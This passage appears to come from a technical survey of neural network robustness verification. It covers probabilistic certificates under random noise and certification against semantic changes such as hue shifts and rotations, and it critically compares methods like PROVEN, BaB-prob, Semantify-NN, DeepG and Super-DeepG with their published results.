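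Independence is a strong assumption, because blur, lighting changes and sensor faults tend to affect neighbouring pixels together. A symmetric weighted sum is not enough in general for the Hoeffding bound to hold under correlated noise, although the published paper says it is. Suppose a single coin toss moves all 784 pixels up or down by ε. The sum is symmetric, but the changes to individual pixels don't cancel out. At 6.5 times the worst-case radius, the linear function in the illustration would be negative half the time, not 0.01% of the time. The paper's conclusion lists tighter bounds for correlated noise as future work.

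The Gaussian formula handles correlation correctly, and it shows how much correlation can reduce the ε that can be guaranteed. Suppose each pixel's noise in the illustration has a standard deviation of ε/3. For a 99.99% guarantee, the formula allows an ε of 22.6 times the worst-case radius if the pixels are independent. This falls to 2.5 times if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, and to 0.8 times if all the pixels move together. Weng and colleagues tested correlated Gaussian noise, but their results were almost identical to those for independent noise. On a two-layer ReLU convolutional network, ε was 0.06975 in both cases. The correlations they simulated evidently had little effect on the weighted sum.

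Another problem is that Gaussian noise has no maximum size. The linear bounds hold only inside the ball, so the formula proves nothing about noise that leaves it. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation so that 99.7% of the distribution lies within the ball, which they call the 3-sigma rule. That percentage is correct only for a single pixel. If all 784 pixels are independent and each has a standard deviation of ε/3, the chance that they all stay within ε is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%. The proof doesn't cover the other 88% of noisy images, though the network may well classify them correctly.

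A valid bound subtracts the chance of leaving the ball:

P[margin(X) > 0] ≥ Φ(μ/s) − P[X outside the ball]

Under the 3-sigma rule, this turns a nominal 99.99% into about 12%. If the standard deviation is at most ε/5.5, the chance of leaving the ball falls to about 0.003%, small enough for a 99.99% guarantee. But covering the same noise then requires a ball almost twice as wide, with looser linear bounds. This affects the paper's largest gains, such as a 5.4-fold increase for Gaussian noise on the two-layer arctan network. The results for bounded noise don't have this problem.

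### Later probabilistic verifiers

PROVEN computes one linear bound for the whole ball. If that bound is too loose to reach the required probability, PROVEN gives no answer. Later verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds the probability of each case and keeps splitting the unresolved ones. Given enough time, this can resolve problems that PROVEN can't.

One way to do this is to split the input region. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) introduced PV, a verifier that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a probability. PV took an average of 21 seconds on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance problems, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. The general problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Splitting the input region quickly becomes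 impractical as the number of inputs grows.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the splits more carefully. They sample inputs to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, divide the input space into boxes along that boundary and use CROWN to check each box. Their lower bound is the sum of the Gaussian probabilities of the boxes proved safe. Noise outside those boxes never counts as safe, which avoids PROVEN's problem with unbounded noise. The method ran up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound.

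For images, splitting neurons works better. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits an undecided ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases, so it no longer needs relaxing. It bounds the probability that each case occurs with a positive margin, then adds the bounds. Before any splits, this is essentially PROVEN's calculation. Wang and Tsiotras proved that for ReLU networks the splitting eventually gives an answer.

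They compared the methods on 30 images per network, asking whether the prediction would beat one random rival class with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise. Each method had two minutes per image. The table shows how often each one reached an answer, using the better of two BaB-prob versions:

| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
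| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 256 | 17% | 17% | 97% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |

PROVEN took at most 0.05 seconds per image on these networks, while BaB-prob averaged over a minute on the hardest ones. Wang and Tsiotras wrote that PROVEN scaled best among existing analytical methods. On collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs, PV solved 92% of the problems, BaB-prob 48% and PROVEN 10%.

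Wang and Tsiotras had to write their own version of PROVEN for this comparison. They cut off the Gaussian noise outside a ball containing 99.7% of it. This percentage covers all the pixels jointly, so the cutoff changes the probability by at most 0.3 percentage points. To save time, they estimated the probability of each case from 100,000 samples. BaB-prob's answers in these tests are therefore statistical, although nearly all had a confidence above 99.99%.

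*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to tighten the linear bounds themselves. The method, PT-LiRPA, runs random inputs from the ball through the network and records the lowest and highest value at each neuron. These ranges are narrower than the proven ones, so they give tighter bounds. In a small example where the network's true minimum was −33, CROWN's lower bound was −42 and PT-LiRPA's was −34.4.

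PT-LiRPA certified values of ε up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's and up to 2.26 times as large as randomized smoothing's, with at least 99% confidence. These ratios compare different kinds of guarantee. PROVEN gives a proven upper bound on the probability that random noise changes the network's prediction. PT-LiRPA estimates ranges by sampling, so it may miss the extreme values that an adversary would look for. The basic version of its guarantee covers only a chosen fraction of the ball, and extending it to the whole ball requires an assumption about how the most extreme sampled values are distributed.

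## Certifying against rotations and colour shifts: Semantify-NN

PROVEN replaces a certain guarantee with a probabilistic one, but still considers only a ball of small pixel changes. Many everyday alterations fall far outside that ball. Shifting the hue of a pure red pixel by 30 degrees, towards orange, raises its green channel from zero to half its full range. That change is more than 250 times larger than the worst-case ℓ∞ radii reported above for CIFAR-10 networks, which are all below 0.002. Yet the shift changes only the hue angle, and a person would still recognise the object.

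*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presents Semantify-NN, a method for certifying networks against changes described by a few meaningful parameters, such as a rotation angle or a hue shift. It certifies a network over a range of these parameters instead of a range for each pixel.

A network's ℓ∞ robustness is also a poor guide to its robustness to such changes. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared two small traffic-sign networks under simulated haze, on a scale from 0 (clear) to 1 (solid haze). For one image, the second network was more robust to ℓ∞ changes, since the smallest change that caused an error was 0.006, against 0.002 for the first. But the first network withstood more haze, 0.623 against 0.525.

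### Changes that can and cannot be enumerated

Some semantic perturbations can be certified by trying every case, without linear bounds. An image 28 pixels wide has fewer than a thousand whole-pixel shifts, so a program can test them all. It can also test every placement of a square patch that covers part of the image, if the patch's corner always sits on a pixel. Mohapatra and colleagues checked both perturbations this way, in under 1.4 seconds on every network. On a three-layer MNIST network, the limits averaged 4.1 pixels for the length of a shift and 11.1 pixels for the side of a patch.

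A rotation angle can take any real value, so even a million evenly spaced tests between 0 and 90 degrees leave gaps of 0.00009 degrees where an error could lie. Patches that can sit between pixels raise the same problem. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *OccRob* that verifying robustness to such patches is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They encode the patch's position and size as extra layers in front of the classifier and pass the combined network to an exact solver. Semantify-NN uses the same construction for continuous parameters, but with linear bounds instead of an exact solver.

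### Turning a hue shift into a layer

Semantify-NN places a semantic perturbation layer, or SP-layer, before an unchanged classifier. The layer takes the parameters of the change, such as a rotation angle, and outputs the altered image. The original image is fixed, so its pixel values become weights and constants inside the layer. The combined network maps one or two parameters to class scores, which a verifier such as CROWN or CNN-Cert can bound by linear relaxation.

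For hue, Mohapatra and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60 degrees. Red is at 0, yellow at 1, green at 2, cyan at 3 and blue at 4. Suppose a pixel has hue h and the shift is ε. Its new hue is h′ = h + ε, wrapped round if it leaves the scale, and its new green value is d·φ(h′) + m. Here m is the value of the pixel's weakest channel, d is the gap between its strongest and weakest channels, and

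φ(h′) = ReLU(h′) − ReLU(h′ − 1) − ReLU(h′ − 3) + ReLU(h′ − 4)

This function rises from 0 to 1 between red and yellow, stays at 1 until cyan, and falls back to 0 at blue. Similar sums give the red and blue channels.

For pure red, h = 0, d = 1 and m = 0. A shift of 30 degrees gives h′ = 0.5, which turns on only the first ReLU, so green becomes 0.5 and the pixel becomes (1, 0.5, 0). For any shift from 0 to 60 degrees towards yellow, the pixel is (1, ε, 0). The layer is linear over that range, so relaxing it adds no error.

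The SP-layer also encodes the fact that all the pixels change together. Suppose an image contains two pure red pixels with green values G₁ and G₂, and the margin is 0.3 + G₁ − G₂. Under a hue shift of up to 30 degrees, each green value lies between 0 and 0.5. A verifier given only those two ranges must allow for G₁ = 0 and G₂ = 0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.2. With the SP-layer, both values equal ε and cancel, so the margin is exactly 0.3.

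The other colour changes need only small variations on this layer. For saturation, the layer moves each channel towards or away from the pixel's lightness, and the function ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1) keeps the new saturation between 0 and 1. The same function keeps pixel values in range after a joint change of brightness b and contrast c, which turns a pixel value x into (1 + c)x + b. A lightness change to l′ must remove all colour at black and white and allow the most colour halfway between them. The factor that does this is

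ReLU(2l′) − 2·ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2)

The paper prints this formula with its signs reversed, which would put the factor at its maximum for black and white pixels.

Rotation is much harder to bound. Each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of the original pixels close to the point it came from. The weight of any one original pixel is zero at most angles, but rises to as much as 1 and falls again within a narrow range. A straight line that stays above this spike is far too high at almost all other angles.

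### Splitting the range

One remedy, which Mohapatra and colleagues call explicit splitting, is to cut the parameter range into parts and run a separate proof for each. If every part passes, the whole range is safe. The lines fit better over narrower parts, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of parts. A few parts were enough for colour changes, but rotations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 needed around 40,000, which was too many to run.

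Implicit splitting reduces the computation needed. The verifier bounds the rotated image separately for each small part of the angle range and computes every neuron's pre-activation range for each part. It then merges these ranges, taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, and uses the result to draw one pair of bounding lines per neuron that is valid for all the parts. This lets it do the heavy matrix calculations once instead of once per part.

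Mohapatra and colleagues proved a limit on what shared lines can certify. If one pass certifies a set of images using the same lines for all of them, it also certifies every image in their convex hull, meaning every pixel-by-pixel weighted average of them. The pass gives a linear lower bound on the margin that is positive at each image in the set. At a weighted average of the images, the bound equals the same weighted average of its values at those images, so it is also positive. The bound still holds there because the neurons stay within the ranges for which the lines are valid.

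Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A single pass that certified both copies as a 3 would also certify the 8 as a 3. If the network correctly recognises the 8, such a pass cannot succeed, however tight the lines are. Certifying a wide range of rotations therefore takes several passes.

Implicit splitting uses the same lines for all its parts, so it can't avoid this limit. In a test on ten MNIST images, the verifier cut the range into explicit pieces and each piece into 20 implicit parts. It certified an average of 50.2 degrees with pieces 1 degree wide, but only 30 degrees with pieces 3 degrees wide. When it cut the 3-degree pieces into ten implicit parts instead, it certified nothing.

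This should be less of a problem for small colour shifts. As the hue shift grows, the image moves along a straight line in pixel space until some pixel reaches a kink in its ReLU formula. Averaging images on that line gives only other images on the line.

### What Semantify-NN certified

Mohapatra and colleagues tested each network on 200 random images, with a random rival class for each. The baseline in the table below converts the parameter range into a separate range for each pixel and ignores how the pixels move together. Hue is on the 0–6 scale, and saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1:

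| Change and network | Pixel ranges | SP-layer | SP-layer with explicit splitting | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR-10 convolutional | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Hue, CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue, traffic signs, 4 layers of 256 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10 convolutional | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness, CIFAR-10 convolutional | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

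On the first network, the certified hue shift grew from about 3 degrees with pixel ranges to 24 with the SP-layer and 108 with splitting. The attack found errors at 118 degrees on average. The overall gain is 39-fold, which the paper lists as "38.00x" because its CIFAR-10 rows give the relative increase.

The paper's introduction states that the SP-layer alone makes the radii roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than the baselines'. But its tables show gains of about 8 to 59 times over the baseline above, and at most about 110 times over a cruder one that gives every pixel the same range.

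Most of these certificates are much closer to the attack bound than the ℓ∞ certificates for convolutional networks, for which the attack bound was 1.8 to 24 times the certified radius. With only one parameter, the verifier can split the whole range finely, and the attack can search it on a fine grid.

The rotation results, in degrees, are more uneven:

| Network | One pass | One pass, 10 implicit parts | Pieces of 0.5°, 100 implicit parts each | Attack bound |
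|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| Traffic signs, 4 layers of 256 | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |

Mohapatra and colleagues describe the refined certificates as close to the attack bounds. That is fair for MNIST and the traffic signs, but the certificate for the CIFAR-10 convolutional network reaches only about a third of the attack bound. The parts may still have been too wide for that network. Each implicit part covers 0.005 degrees, barely less than the 0.008 degrees that a single pass can certify. On the first MNIST network, a single pass can certify more than 100 times the width of a part.

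Certifying 46 degrees in half-degree pieces takes more than 90 passes, and each extra parameter multiplies that number. If each of two parameters needed 100 pieces, the pair would need 10,000. The published tests of continuous changes use at most two parameters and small images.

*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) later improved the splitting with VeeP, which uses the results of earlier pieces to predict how wide the next one can be. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP certified on average at least 96% of the largest certifiable range of colour, brightness and contrast changes, while equal-sized pieces covered 73%. VeeP also handled AlexNet, a much larger classifier, on photographs from ImageNet.

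### Tighter bounds for rotations

VeeP chooses better pieces but relies on an existing verifier to bound each one. For rotations, those bounds were the main weakness. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified geometric robustness* that Semantify-NN's rotation bounds are loose because it approximates each operation in the transformation separately.

DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) presented in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bounds the whole transformation at once. For each pixel, it fits a line beneath sampled values and then lowers it enough to be valid between the samples, much as PROVER later did with planes for LSTMs. DeepG uses a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change to calculate how far to lower the line.

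In the paper's example, an image rotates by an angle θ between 0 and π/4 radians. One pixel has values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at five sampled angles, and the best line beneath them is 1.07 − 0.9θ. Between the samples, this line exceeds the true value by at most 0.08, plus a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by the sum of the two, 0.10, gives the valid lower bound 0.97 − 0.9θ.

Balunović and colleagues also measured the benefit of treating the transformation as a whole. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of images, compared with 14% for linear bounds on each separate operation and none for interval arithmetic.

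*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) took the opposite approach. Its verifier, FGV, uses crude intervals, but it runs on graphics processors and can handle very many narrow pieces. It computed rotation bounds for a batch of 256 MNIST images in 0.0029 seconds, while Semantify-NN's algorithm took 33 seconds. FGV is fast enough to use during training, so Yang and colleagues trained networks to be easy for it to certify. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, it certified 89.8% of the 10,000 MNIST test images on a network trained this way. It certified none on a network with the same architecture that was trained with ordinary adversarial training and randomly shifted images.

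Cohen and colleagues wanted DeepG's precision at something like FGV's speed, without special training. Their Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's linear programs with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. They package the transformation as a first layer added to the classifier, much like an SP-layer but with tighter bounds. On 100 MNIST images rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, the results were:

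| Method | Width of each piece | Images certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.4 |
| Piecewise-linear bounds | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.1 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.4 |

The network classified only 98 of the images correctly before rotation, so the last two rows show the best possible result. The speed-up comes partly from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The figures for piecewise-linear bounds come from their original publication.

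Cohen and colleagues left Semantify-NN out of their tests because Yang and colleagues had found it less precise than DeepG and slower than FGV. On a Tiny ImageNet network with no geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

In 2024, Batten and colleagues introduced piecewise-linear bounds, which place several lines above and below each pixel's curve. These bounds follow the curve more closely than one line does, but the region between them is still convex, so the rotated 3s pose the same problem and wide ranges still need splitting.

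Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended these bounds to camera movement, which changes perspective as well as position. Their method assumes that the scene is mostly flat, like a road sign or a runway, and that nothing blocks the view. They certified 76% of MNIST images when the camera turned sideways by up to 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10. For a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) deals with scenes where several objects transform differently.

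### Larger images and changes without a formula

Randomized smoothing can handle larger images if the random noise acts on the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *TSS*. It works most directly when applying a transformation twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter, as with Gaussian blur. Rotation lacks this property because each rotation involves estimating pixel values between grid points, and the errors build up. TSS therefore samples many angles and bounds the error between them.

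TSS achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. ImageNet's photographs are far larger than the images in Semantify-NN's tests. As with ordinary smoothing, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and has a small chance of being wrong. *GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to changes such as zoom blur and pixelation.

All these methods need a formula for the transformation, and nobody has a simple one for snowfall or for a face closing its eyes. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) use a generative model, a network that produces images from lists of numbers. Shifting those numbers in a particular direction changes the weather, the artistic style or a facial expression, and their method certifies the classifier along that direction. The proof covers only images that the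 generative model produces, so its value for real snow depends on how realistic the generated snow is.
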